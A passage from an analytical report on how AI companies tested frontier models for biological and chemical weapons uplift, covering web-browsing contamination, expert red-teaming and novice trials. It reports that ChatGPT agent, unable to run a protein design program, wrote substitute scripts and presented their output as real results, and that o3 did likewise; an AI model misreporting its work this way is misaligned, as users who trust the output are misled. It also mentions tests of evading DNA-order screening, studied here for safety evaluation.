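Anthropic's rule is easier to apply consistently because nobody has to decide which particular gain matters. Its weakness is that the safeguards depend as much on the tests as on the model. If the tests become too easy for every new model, all of them will need ASL-3, including some that might pose little danger, and the label will be of little use for telling which models are more dangerous.

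Google also took precautions when it couldn't rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, so all three companies protected a model before they had settled how dangerous it was. But Google treated its doubt as temporary, and three months later it reported that the doubt was resolved. This shows that a company can revise a precautionary finding downwards, though it would be a better precedent if Google had published its reasons.

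OpenAI gave its first High rating to a browsing agent, whereas Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections to a general model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic therefore did not need to show that its concerns about the model came from web access.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the next threshold

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 under ASL-3 in November 2025, its main uncertainty was about a higher threshold than before: CBRN-4, which covers substantial help to a state weapons programme. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that it had ruled this out less clearly than it would have liked.

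Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.5 from different points in training, including helpful-only versions, and used the highest score any of them achieved. This should make an underestimate less likely than testing only the final model would. One team wrote up the findings and a separate team critiqued them.

Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well as previous Claude models, or slightly better, on tests of biological knowledge, reasoning and creativity. The change was larger in a trial with experts, where people who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those who used earlier models. The protocols from the Opus 4.5 users still contained critical errors and would not have worked.

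Those errors are the best evidence that the model was below CBRN-4, but Anthropic had trouble saying how far below. The threshold concerns help that would raise a second-tier state programme to the standard of a first-tier one. Anthropic said it had a limited understanding of such programmes, partly because the information is restricted, so it could not easily tell which abilities would provide that help. A better biology test alone would not solve this problem.

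The contrast with Claude Opus 4 is a little awkward. In May, Anthropic applied a threshold's safeguards to that model because it could not confidently rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In November, it decided that the later model was below the next threshold, although it was not fully satisfied with the case for ruling it out. One difference is that the expert trial had produced some direct evidence of failure. Still, a rule that depends on whether a company has shown enough evidence lets the company decide how much is enough, and Anthropic expected that a clear rule-out would soon become difficult or impossible.

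In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, also under ASL-3. It rewrote its policy that month, so the ASL-3 label comes from the earlier version.

### What the biology tests did with the web

Google used the web mainly as a baseline in its CBRN tests. Experts testing Deep Think compared it with web searches, and those testing Gemini 3 Pro compared it with their internet-only summaries. Google does not mention giving either model a search tool in these tests. In separate tests of Deep Think on machine-learning research, Google left out two tasks that needed internet access, citing security.

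Comparing a model with the web helps answer the objection that AI only repeats what a search would find, but it doesn't measure what happens when the model can also search, as it can in Deep Research. Gemini 3 Pro's answers often lacked detail. Some of that detail might be in papers that a search tool could retrieve, or it might be tacit knowledge that no search would supply. Google could find out by running the same scenarios with search switched on.

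Anthropic gave its models tools in at least some biology tests. Future of Life Institute reviewers noted that Anthropic had developed the long virology tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with SecureBio, and described the tasks as agentic, meaning that the model works through a series of steps. They also noted that Anthropic had run no chemical risk evaluations for that model. The Stack quotes Anthropic's finding that, in computational and creative biology tests for the Claude 4 models, the model could not complete the tasks consistently "despite extensive elicitation with bio-specific tools".

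That result suggests that specialised tools were not enough to make the model reliable at technical biology in May 2025. It is weaker evidence about the effect of web search, because a biology program can analyse a sequence, while a search product can find an obscure paper and connect it with others. SecureBio had found that ChatGPT agent improved on o3 mainly at finding and combining sources, so a test with specialised tools is a poor substitute for one with browsing.

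The table sets the main findings beside OpenAI's ratings of its two products.

| Company | Model or product | Date | Finding in biology or CBRN | Web access in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deep research | February 2025 | Medium, with several tests "on the cusp" of High | Yes, with browsing on and off |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Could not rule out the uplift that requires ASL-3 | Biology tools in some tests |
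| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Treated as High, as a precaution | Yes, including in SecureBio's tests |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Alert threshold reached; critical level undecided, later found not reached | Web used as the comparison; no search tool mentioned for the model |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Alert threshold not reached, under a new definition | Web used as the comparison; no search tool mentioned for the model |
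| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | ASL-3; CBRN-4 not crossed, but less clearly than Anthropic wanted | Search tested as a general skill, in a separate chapter |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | ASL-3 | Search tested as a general skill, in a separate chapter |

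## Question tests with and without web access

OpenAI relied heavily on written questions to estimate what deep research and ChatGPT agent could tell someone about biological weapons. It compared the models' scores with those of human specialists and ran several of the deep research tests with and without web access. In the biology tests for which OpenAI gave a figure, browsing raised scores by one to four percentage points.

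These small gains are hard to interpret. A model with web access might inflate its score by finding the test's answers online. It might also find scientific information that would help someone planning an attack, which is the kind of help the tests are meant to detect.

### What the questions ask

The long-form biorisk questions ask for detailed written answers about making a biological threat, covering five stages from the first idea to release. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, which has experience with dangerous pathogens in national security work. Another OpenAI model, o1-preview, grades the answers against a rubric. OpenAI checked the model's grades against a biosecurity expert's and adjusted the rubric based on the expert's comments.

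Gryphon also helped write a multiple-choice set on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The tacit knowledge questions are meant to be obscure to outsiders, who would have to track down the relevant papers' authors or know people in the field. The troubleshooting questions are meant to be answerable only by people who have tried the procedure themselves.

Three other question sets test whether a model can work out why a laboratory experiment went wrong. SecureBio supplied 350 multiple-choice virology questions that test whether a model can use images as well as text. For ProtocolQA, the research organisation FutureHouse inserted glaring errors into published laboratory procedures. Each question describes the result, and the model must say how to fix it. OpenAI turned 108 of the ProtocolQA multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, which are harder and closer to real use. BioLP-Bench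 is a public set of 800 short-answer questions based on just 11 laboratory procedures.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and OpenAI used its 1,520 biology questions. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote two private question sets on nuclear and radiological threats. One has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, and the other has 87 harder questions that require expert knowledge, calculations and connections between fields.

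An expert baseline is the score that human experts reach on the same test as the model, and it depends on how the tester combines their answers. On the tacit knowledge set, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, while the consensus score, which uses the answer most experts chose for each question, was 80%. A model that scores between these two figures does better than most individual experts but worse than their consensus.

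OpenAI tested 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience on ProtocolQA. Their median score was 42%. OpenAI also reported a consensus score of 54% in its 2025 cards, but in its September 2026 card it described 54% as the 80th-percentile expert's score.

### What browsing added for deep research

OpenAI reported these results in February 2025:

| Question set | Without browsing | With browsing | Expert baseline |
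|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 68% | 72% | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) |
| WMDP biology | About 87% | 90% | None given |
| BioLP-Bench | Above 38.4% | About 2 points higher | 38.4% |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 27% | 28% | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) |
| Virology troubleshooting | Lower | 55% | 40% (average) |

These scores are for the released version, except for tacit knowledge, where OpenAI doesn't specify the version. The 72% tacit knowledge score must be the one with web access because the card reports a 4% gain from browsing, although it lists the two scores in an order that suggests browsing made the model worse.

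Some of these gains are only a few questions. The tacit knowledge set has 60 questions, according to the card OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If it was the same size in February 2025, browsing added two or three correct answers. On ProtocolQA it added about one. The 3-point gain on WMDP represents about 46 questions, so it is less likely to be due to chance. But WMDP is public, and the model may have found discussions of it online.

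OpenAI's confidence intervals don't fully address this problem. OpenAI calculates them from the model's repeated attempts at the same questions, so they leave out how much the score might change with different questions. OpenAI acknowledges that this can make the intervals too narrow for small question sets. For a score near 70% on 60 questions, the choice of questions alone creates an uncertainty of roughly 12 points either way. Comparing scores with and without browsing is more precise because the model answers the same questions both times, but a difference of two or three questions is still weak evidence.

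Two months later, OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* made the same comparison for newer models. Browsing added 7 points to o3's tacit knowledge score and nothing to o4-mini's. Perhaps a stronger model makes better use of what it finds, but with so few questions the difference could be noise.

On the virology questions, the pre-mitigation version of deep research scored 62% with browsing, 7 points more than the released version. Safety training may have lowered the released version's score. GPT-4o, an older model, scored about 41%, which is 21 points below the pre-mitigation version but still just above the human average, so passing that baseline is only a weak warning sign.

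The long-form questions deal most directly with weapons, but the published results show little about how much browsing helps models answer them. Pre-mitigation deep research scored above 20% in every category without browsing, and ChatGPT agent and o3 later did so with browsing, but 20% is a low threshold. OpenAI nevertheless thought in February that the test was nearing saturation, meaning it would soon no longer distinguish between strong models.

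The released version of deep research scored 74% with browsing on the harder nuclear set, the best of the models tested. On the general nuclear engineering set, it scored only 3 points more than o1. OpenAI reported no expert baseline for either set, so it is hard to judge how good 74% is. OpenAI considers physical obstacles especially important for nuclear risk, because governments tightly control fissile material and enrichment equipment is expensive and hard to hide.

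### How browsing contaminates a test

Browsing-based contamination occurs when a model gets a higher test score because it found answers or hints online. AI developers try to keep test questions out of training data, but a model that can search the web during the test could still find the answers in an answer key, a worked solution or a forum discussion.

OpenAI's best example comes from cybersecurity, where it tested deep research on more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges. In each challenge, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a secret string of text, called the flag. Some people who had solved the challenges had posted explanations online, where deep research found crucial steps or the flag itself in many runs.

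| Difficulty | Solved within 12 attempts, no browsing | Solved within 12 attempts, with browsing | Single-attempt success, with browsing | Single-attempt success, contaminated runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

With browsing, the model's 12-attempt score on college-level hacking challenges rose from middling to excellent. This score counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, so it can make a model that occasionally finds a solution online look much more skilled. If a model had a one-in-ten chance of finding the solution online on each attempt, it would find it at least once in 12 attempts about 72% of the time.

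OpenAI therefore looked at single attempts and removed the runs in which the model had found hints or solutions. This lowered the success rate by almost a third on college challenges and two-fifths on professional ones. The remaining scores were within the margin of error of the scores without browsing, and OpenAI attributed the apparent benefit of browsing mainly to contamination.

The correction is approximate. Sometimes the model found only part of a solution or came across a challenge's source code without looking for the answer, so someone had to decide what counted as a hint. OpenAI did not count explanations of different challenges as contamination. Some of the removed runs might have succeeded without the hint, which would make the corrected scores too low. The remaining runs may also cover an easier or harder mix of challenges than the full test.

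The contamination did not affect the cybersecurity rating, because deep research stayed below the High threshold even when OpenAI counted every contaminated run. An inflated score can therefore still be useful as an upper limit if it falls below the level that would cause concern.

From April 2025, OpenAI reported capture-the-flag results without browsing. For ChatGPT agent, it also switched to a newer set of challenges, on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower. The agent did about as well as o3 and o4-mini.

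In biology, OpenAI looked for contamination partly by comparing scores with and without browsing. It treated the small differences on ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench as signs that the model was not finding answers online. But deep research scored lower with browsing on some programming tests, so browsing can also hurt performance, and a small difference might come from two larger effects that cancel out. The comparison also can't detect answers the model had already seen in training.

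Web access can also lower a score if the answer key is wrong. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, ChatGPT agent scored 91.4% and o3 with browsing scored 95.4%. OpenAI investigated and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the marking, including some where Wikipedia may have been wrong.

### ChatGPT agent and the lowered o3 score

In April 2025 the helpful-only version of o3 scored 43% on ProtocolQA with browsing. It was the only model in that round to beat the median expert's 42%. In July OpenAI reported a lower score for the same version of o3, explaining that it had done more to remove contamination. With the correction, no model beat the median expert.

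The correction also changed which model came first. The helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent got the highest ProtocolQA score in July, but it too was below 42%. If o3 had kept its 43%, it would have stayed ahead, so the agent's lead depends on OpenAI having cleaned both models' results equally well.

OpenAI described its cleaning method for ProtocolQA in August 2025. OpenAI removes websites on a blocklist from the search results. A classifier then flags runs in which the model appears to have cheated, and staff review all flagged runs by hand. This is more careful than comparing two scores, although the classifier could miss a run in which the model picked up a subtle hint.

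ChatGPT agent did less well on the other biology tests. On the virology questions, its helpful-only version scored no higher than earlier models, even with browsing. On the tacit knowledge test, it beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the consensus of experts. Browsing helped somewhat on that test, but in August OpenAI wrote that o3 was still the highest scorer.

OpenAI reported a new best score for the agent on only one of its four automated biology tests. This is weak evidence for the incremental improvement OpenAI cited when it treated the agent as High. SecureBio's literature-search questions provided better evidence, because the agent clearly beat o3 on them.

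### When looking something up is the danger

If a model looks up an answer, a reasoning test no longer shows whether the model can solve the problem itself. But for someone seeking hazardous information, it may not matter whether the model worked out the answer or found it in an old paper. A risk test that excludes everything the model looked up could therefore miss some of the risk it was meant to measure.

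One way to decide which pages to remove is to ask whether they would help a person outside the test. The flag from a published hacking challenge is useless against any other system, so OpenAI was right to exclude it. An answer key to a biology test is similarly useless in a laboratory. But a scientific paper explaining why an experiment fails would help a real user as much as it helps the model.

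The distinction between tests with and without web access matters especially for the High threshold in biology, which concerns known threats. Much of the information a novice would need already exists, so finding and combining it is a large part of the help a deep research product could give. The distinction matters less for the Critical threshold, because an expert designing a new threat can't look up the result.

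OpenAI applied this reasoning to the virology questions. SecureBio had never published them, so the model could not find their answers. It could still find useful scientific information, and OpenAI counted the resulting improvement as real.

ProtocolQA is a harder case because its questions start from published procedures. A model might find the original and compare it with the faulty version, as someone with a failing experiment could. If OpenAI blocks the original procedures, the test leaves out a realistic form of help. If it allows them, part of the score reflects the model's ability to compare two texts, which would be less useful to a person whose mistake was not in the written procedure. OpenAI doesn't say which sites it blocks.

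Browsing also has few chances to help on these questions. OpenAI chose the tacit knowledge questions because their answers are hard to find in writing, so web access should help only slightly. Models already score about 90% on WMDP, which leaves little room for improvement. A better test of a deep research product would use unpublished questions whose answers depend on scattered published work.

A small gain from browsing also doesn't mean that the product gives people little uplift. Comparing deep research with and without browsing measures what the web adds to the model, not what the model adds for a person with a search engine. If a novice with a search engine scored 35% on the tacit knowledge questions, the product would have scored 37 points more than the novice, even though browsing added only 4 points to the model's score. OpenAI's question tests have no such novice group, so they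 don't measure this difference.

### From a score to a risk

Deep research scored 68% on tacit knowledge questions without browsing, which supports the point by Boaz Barak of OpenAI that these models do more than repeat what a search would find. OpenAI and Gryphon had never published the questions, so a leaked answer key doesn't explain the score.

The score is weaker evidence that a novice could use the knowledge. In a test, an expert has already identified the problem and described it clearly. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, or even that it has failed. Multiple-choice questions also include the right answer, and the tacit knowledge set has four options per question, so a person guessing would get about 25%.

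Deep research's 28% on ProtocolQA may be a better guide to its practical usefulness, because the model had to produce the solution itself. But the score measures written advice, and someone would still have to carry out the fix by hand.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the 19 scientists in its ProtocolQA expert baseline could search the web. If they couldn't, comparing them with a browsing model partly measures web access. A written test also doesn't let scientists inspect the samples or ask a colleague, which they could do at work.

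Even a perfectly measured score would not show by itself how dangerous a model is. AI Lab Watch complained in *ChatGPT Agent* that it was very unclear which test results would concern OpenAI. For deep research, OpenAI had used what it calls indicators to connect scores with risk levels, but the card gave no numerical cut-offs for biology.

### The same tests in 2026

By September 2026 OpenAI was publishing a threshold for each biology test, based on expert performance. The results for GPT-6 Astra were:

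| Test | Score | Score if refusals count as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted tacit knowledge score is lower than deep research's score from 19 months earlier. This doesn't mean GPT-6 Astra has less tacit knowledge, because refusals and partial answers account for the 16-question gap between its unadjusted and adjusted scores. These two scores give a very wide range for its actual knowledge, so testing a helpful-only version would be more informative.

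The virology scores aren't comparable with those from early 2025 because SecureBio changed the format so that a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Experts averaged 22.1% on this version, but models soon passed them. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model to have outscored every expert before it, and GPT-5.5 was the first from OpenAI. GPT-5.5 also saturated the professional capture-the-flag challenges, which were the only level OpenAI still reported by then.

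ProtocolQA has remained difficult for longer. GPT-6 Astra still scores below the threshold, even after the adjustment for refusals. The model may be worse than good scientists at repairing experiments, but experts also missed many of the questions, so some may be ambiguous or have more than one reasonable answer.

OpenAI introduced TroubleshootingBench in August 2025 to address contamination. Scientists wrote down procedures they had used in their own laboratories, and had to substantially change several steps of any procedure that came from a publication. They wrote three questions about realistic mistakes for each of the 52 procedures. OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th-percentile score of 12 other experts. The questions have stayed private, but OpenAI may now retire this test and one other.

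Several of OpenAI's newest biology tests use unpublished experimental results, which a model can't look up. In one, the model must predict how mutations affect a well-studied human protein. Because some facts about this protein are public, OpenAI gives the model the results for about half the mutations, including the well-studied ones, and tests it on the rest. This works well for the Critical threshold but is less useful for the High threshold, where finding existing information is part of the danger.

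## Hands-on assessments by biosecurity specialists

OpenAI also asked biosecurity specialists to use deep research and ChatGPT agent and judge the results. They found both products better than earlier models at finding and connecting published work. Neither product gave experts significant help in designing a workable new threat. Specialists who used ChatGPT agent thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, although some of its mistakes could set a user back by months.

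### What specialists add to a question set

A question set fixes the model's tasks in advance, whereas a specialist can follow up on a vague answer and see whether the model supplies the missing detail or makes something up. Specialists can also ask for several things at once, as a real user would, and check whether the parts fit together. This matters because a plan can be correct at every step and still fail if one step leaves the material in a state that the next can't use.

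Specialists can also judge whether an answer would work outside the test. One of SecureBio's tests asks a model to get a DNA order past suppliers' safety screening. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra had produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks on both of the test's criteria. But SecureBio's experts reviewed the answer and doubted its efficiency and reliability, and they could not say whether it was feasible in practice.

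Hands-on testing by specialists is hard to repeat. Two specialists will ask different questions and may rate the same answer differently. A new model can also seem more capable than the last one because its assessors have had more practice at prompting.

Most of the specialists described here used helpful-only or pre-mitigation versions. Others tried to break the safeguards on the product itself, which is a different kind of assessment.

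### Ideas for new threats

For both products, OpenAI hired Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, to find out whether the model could help design a new biological threat. The assessment tested the model's reasoning more than its ability to search.

In February 2025, biosecurity specialists worked through 31 scenarios with the pre-mitigation version of deep research. They saw a meaningful improvement over o1. Both models were good at gathering relevant biological knowledge, but deep research could also connect knowledge from unrelated sources and apply it in a new way. It understood questions better and gave more detailed answers. But the specialists rated none of the scenarios high or critical, and OpenAI reported that the model still could not give an answer that was both novel and technically feasible.

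Feasibility and novelty are each easy to achieve alone, because a model can repeat what is already known or propose something new that wouldn't work. Since nobody could responsibly build the designs to test them, the specialists had to judge feasibility on paper, and they may have rejected an idea that would have worked or accepted one that wouldn't.

Thirty-one scenarios are enough to show that dangerous answers were uncommon, but not to rule them out. If 9% of such scenarios led to a high-risk answer, a tester would still see none in 31 about one time in twenty. A determined user could also try many more than 31 times, but would then need to recognise the one good idea among the bad ones.

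Signature Science repeated the exercise with ChatGPT agent in July. The specialists found that the agent could effectively bring together the published literature on modifying and creating threats, but gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing a new, feasible and dangerous one. They did not rate any scenario "Critical".

That result rules out less than the similar-sounding one from February. Under the February rules, help with a new threat could earn a High rating, but by July only the Critical rating covered it. OpenAI could therefore have left an answer unmentioned in July that would have counted as High in February. OpenAI also did not say how many scenarios the specialists tried the second time.

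### Finding and combining sources

SecureBio did the most varied testing of ChatGPT agent. Eight members of its AI team used a helpful-only version through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. They asked it questions from SecureBio's private tests, gave it practical computing tasks and probed it freely.

The agent performed at about o3's level, except that it was better at finding and combining sources. SecureBio thought this advantage gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to someone with bad intentions. It was also more accurate than o3 at identifying which routes to harm would be most effective for the least effort. This skill is worrying because it could save a beginner from wasting months on an unworkable plan.

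Two virologists did the free probing, which took about 10 hours. One had 6 years of laboratory experience with highly dangerous human viruses and the other had 10. They noticed that the model's links were more accurate, which is useful even if its summary of a paper is poor, because the user can read the original.

The virologists also found that they could "stack" tasks more effectively than with earlier models. In a single exchange, the agent could supply the background, design an experiment, find procedures and give practical advice. Stacking spares users some of the work of deciding what to ask next, and is probably the clearest example of how a browsing agent differs from the pages it reads. It also creates more chances for error. If four parts each independently had a 90% chance of being right, all four would be right only about two-thirds of the time.

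The computing tasks gave mixed results:

- When SecureBio asked for code to design DNA fragments for a common assembly method, the agent got a perfect score on nearly every run.
- In a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen by evading an established control, it was partly successful and got past an error that usually defeated earlier models.
- When SecureBio asked it to generate protein sequences with a specialised design program, it could not install or run the program. It wrote substitute scripts and then presented their output as the program's real results.

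SecureBio had seen o3 do the same thing after similar failures. A novice who missed the substitution might build on a made-up result.

A change in the product during SecureBio's testing made part of the assessment unreliable. The agent stopped carrying out long chains of searching, reasoning and running code and began answering after one short step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. This affected two of SecureBio's private tests, one about work with high-risk human pathogens and one about general molecular biology. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of what the agent available at launch could do. The lack of a reliable pathogen result matters because that test was among the most relevant to weapons. OpenAI did not report repeating either test.

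### The ten literature questions

The best numerical evidence that the agent had improved comes from World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test of knowledge that only a few specialists have. The model writes its own answers, and SecureBio marks them against a list of what each answer must and must not contain. The test had 70 questions in August 2025, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), an OpenAI paper.

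SecureBio chose ten questions that depended mainly on a thorough literature search. Some needed a fact that appears in only one publication, and others needed facts from a particular set of publications. The agent answered 4 of the 10 correctly. Over ten runs, o3 had averaged 1.5 correct answers.

This is a big difference, but ten questions is a small number. Suppose the agent was really no better than o3 and had a 15% chance on each question, which gives the same average of 1.5. The chance of getting exactly *k* right would be

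C(10, *k*) × 0.15^*k* × 0.85^(10−*k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from ten. This gives about 20% for none right, 35% for one, 28% for two and 13% for three. Those add up to 95%, so an agent no better than o3 would get 4 or more right about 5% of the time.

Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but still a realistic possibility. A score of 4 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the agent might have been barely better than o3 at these questions or several times better.

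The calculation treats all ten questions as equally hard, which they surely weren't. If o3 had a 30% chance on five of them and no chance on the rest, it would still average 1.5 but would score 4 or more only 3% of the time. That makes the agent's result a little more impressive.

SecureBio chose questions that o3 typically got wrong, which has the opposite effect. An equally good agent would probably beat o3 on these questions, because its weak spots would be in different places. o3 may also have missed some of them through bad luck, in which case it would tend to do better on a second try. If its true average was 2 out of 10, an equally good agent would score 4 or more about 12% of the time. At an average of 2.5, it would do so about 22% of the time.

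SecureBio partly addressed this problem with control questions. In its other three tests, it included questions that o3 always answered correctly, so the agent had a chance to do worse. It described no such controls for the ten literature questions, on which the agent had much more room to score above o3 than below it.

Other results make it more believable that the agent improved at literature search. SecureBio gave it 15 hard questions and 10 controls from the Virology Capabilities Test, which has more to do with laboratory troubleshooting. Like o3, the agent passed the controls and failed the hard questions. If it had simply become better at biology, it should have made some progress on the hard questions too. The virologists' remarks about citations and obscure papers also suggest better search. Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that the agent could answer some questions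 that o3 usually couldn't, though the size of its lead is unknown.

### Who could use the help

A separate group of experts thought deep research would not leave the average novice "fully enabled" to create a biological threat. They based this on OpenAI's test results and on limited use of versions of the model with and without safety training. The claim is modest because someone can get a lot of help without being fully enabled, and the most capable novices matter more than the average one.

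OpenAI collected more detailed opinions on ChatGPT agent from seven people with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity. Each spent 3 to 5 hours with a helpful-only version and then filled in a survey. They asked it for procedures, troubleshooting advice and specialist knowledge, and gave it tasks that required action, such as downloading genomes, working with biological design tools and disguising the purchase of dangerous materials.

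The seven experts rated the agent's success at about 7.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. This score averages their opinions about the tasks each expert chose to attempt, so it doesn't mean that the agent completed 77% of the tasks. OpenAI did not publish how much the experts disagreed. With only seven ratings, even a moderate standard deviation of 1.5 would give a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way.

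The average also doesn't show that, at least in July 2025, the agent was more useful to a would-be attacker for providing information than for carrying out tasks. When the experts asked for information, its answers were accurate, detailed and about as good as a specialist's. It did worse when it had to act, perhaps because of technical glitches and incomplete responses. This is a little surprising, because the ability to act was the main thing ChatGPT agent added to deep research.

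The experts expected graduate students and researchers moving in from another field, who already had laboratory experience and judgement, to benefit most. Inexperienced users, such as an undergraduate who knew some biology, would still need both. They thought the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice.

Their reason was that the agent still got details wrong, in ways that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. Such errors can offset the time the agent saves. Suppose it saves a user ten days of reading but has a one-in-ten chance of introducing an error that causes a three-month delay. The expected delay is nine days, which leaves an average gain of only one day. Experience matters so much because someone who can spot the error keeps most of the ten days. Persistence also helps, because someone who can keep going after a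 few failures may eventually find the mistake.

The findings about errors are probably the most reliable evidence from these sessions, because experts routinely spot mistakes in their own field. They have much more trouble predicting what a beginner would do with an answer, partly because they fill in gaps without noticing. As a result, they may overestimate how much a novice would be helped by an answer that seems complete to a specialist. They may also underestimate what a novice could do with weeks of follow-up questions, since they had only an afternoon themselves.

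The people who the experts thought would gain the most fall between OpenAI's categories. A graduate student with laboratory experience is more skilled than the novice in the definition of High, but may know little about dangerous pathogens. The sessions therefore gave OpenAI good reason to worry about misuse, but did not settle whether the agent had reached the High threshold. This fits the precautionary rating OpenAI chose.

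### SecureBio's reports on later models

OpenAI published all of these findings in the system cards for its own products. Nothing suggests that it distorted them, and several are unflattering. But readers can't see the full surveys or SecureBio's original assessment, so they have to trust OpenAI's summary. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of SecureBio's work in 2025, mentions pre-release assessments for AI companies but doesn't name ChatGPT agent.

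Since 2026, SecureBio has aimed to publish its own report alongside the company's wherever disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Its published principles let a company flag confidential business information for removal, but not hide poor results. SecureBio sometimes accepts money to cover the cost of an assessment, but never on condition of a particular result. It also licenses its tests to several AI companies, so it has a commercial relationship with some of the firms it assesses.

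Its reports also describe the testing more fully. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, three specialists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in open conversation with two pre-release versions. One of them gave the model a set of samples and a research aim. The experiments it proposed largely matched a then-unpublished follow-up study, and it correctly interpreted two figures from that study. In February 2025, deep research had produced nothing both novel and feasible. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the GPT-5.5 test involved ordinary research and not weapon design, but planning a workable experiment is a step towards being able to design a weapon.

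The specialists also found that GPT-5.5 acknowledged gaps in its knowledge, which o3 had not done in their earlier tests. It still sometimes cited papers that did not support its claims. When questioned further, it repeated the false conclusion until someone pointed out the error. Accurate links protect less against mistakes if the user doesn't read the linked sources.

SecureBio thought GPT-5.5's tendency to give only high-level answers on risky topics would limit the help it gave novices, but might still let experienced people find the bottlenecks in a project and choose a research direction. The specialists had trouble finding the limits of the model's virology knowledge because the version they tested still had its refusal training. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they also had a version without refusal training. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes "meaningful expert uplift"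 on work that could serve peaceful or harmful ends, although a person still had to make up for the model's limited judgement.

Scores on World-Class Biology give a rough idea of progress since ChatGPT agent. By April 2026 the test had grown to 96 questions, and SecureBio ran each model through it at least ten times. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53%, higher than every human specialist except one who had answered only two questions. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 68%, and GPT-6 Astra about 62%. These scores cannot be compared with the agent's 4 out of 10, because SecureBio had picked those ten questions for their difficulty, but they show that newer models can answer most of the questions on a test meant for a handful of experts.

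Products have continued to change during testing, but SecureBio now records the changes. It got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and reported preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then responded to a gap SecureBio had found in the model's refusals, and SecureBio received updated versions on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Its assessors had less than three weeks in total, a short time for specialists to explore a new model.

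Even with better reporting, a gap remains between an expert's opinion and a real attack. Mueller and Donoughe say it is unclear how benchmark results translate into real-world risk. Turner (2026), who worked at Signature Science for many years, discusses the same gap in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*.

Specialists can reduce guesswork by replacing a rating with a harmless experiment. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a test of a DNA assembly script in a real laboratory. The team ran the experiment three times, and sequencing confirmed that the DNA had assembled correctly each time. SecureBio warned that the test covered only a small part of what an attacker would need, and that many technical and logistical barriers lay outside it.

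## Trials with people who are not biologists

The most direct test of uplift compares people who have the AI with similar people who have only a search engine. OpenAI ran such a trial before it released ChatGPT agent and found no large effect, though the participants used the product with its safeguards on. In Anthropic's trial, people who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards wrote much better plans than people who had only the internet. Outside researchers have since found large gains on written biology problems, but smaller and less certain gains in the laboratory.

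### Why the comparison group matters

A trial with people, unlike a question test, shows whether novices can ask for the right help and judge the answers. It also measures how much the AI adds to what participants could have found without it, which addresses the objection that the product only repeats public information. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that tests should involve real people and compare the AI with the most easily accessible alternative, the internet.

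Ideally, the researchers assign people to the two groups at random. Otherwise the people with the AI might also be more able or more motivated. Randomisation evens out such differences in large groups, but in groups of ten, sizeable differences often remain by chance.

Studies called "uplift" studies don't all make the same comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as the main label for them because the word doesn't specify the design, the quantity being estimated or the direction of the effect. For example, the AI developer Reflection compared its Beam model with a rival, Kimi K3, in a trial described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Twenty people planned the reconstruction of a virus, ten with each model. Reflection found no statistically significant difference and concluded that neither model gives novices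 material help. But nobody in the trial worked with a search engine alone, so the result could have looked the same if both models had helped a great deal.

### OpenAI's quizzes on abrin and anthrax

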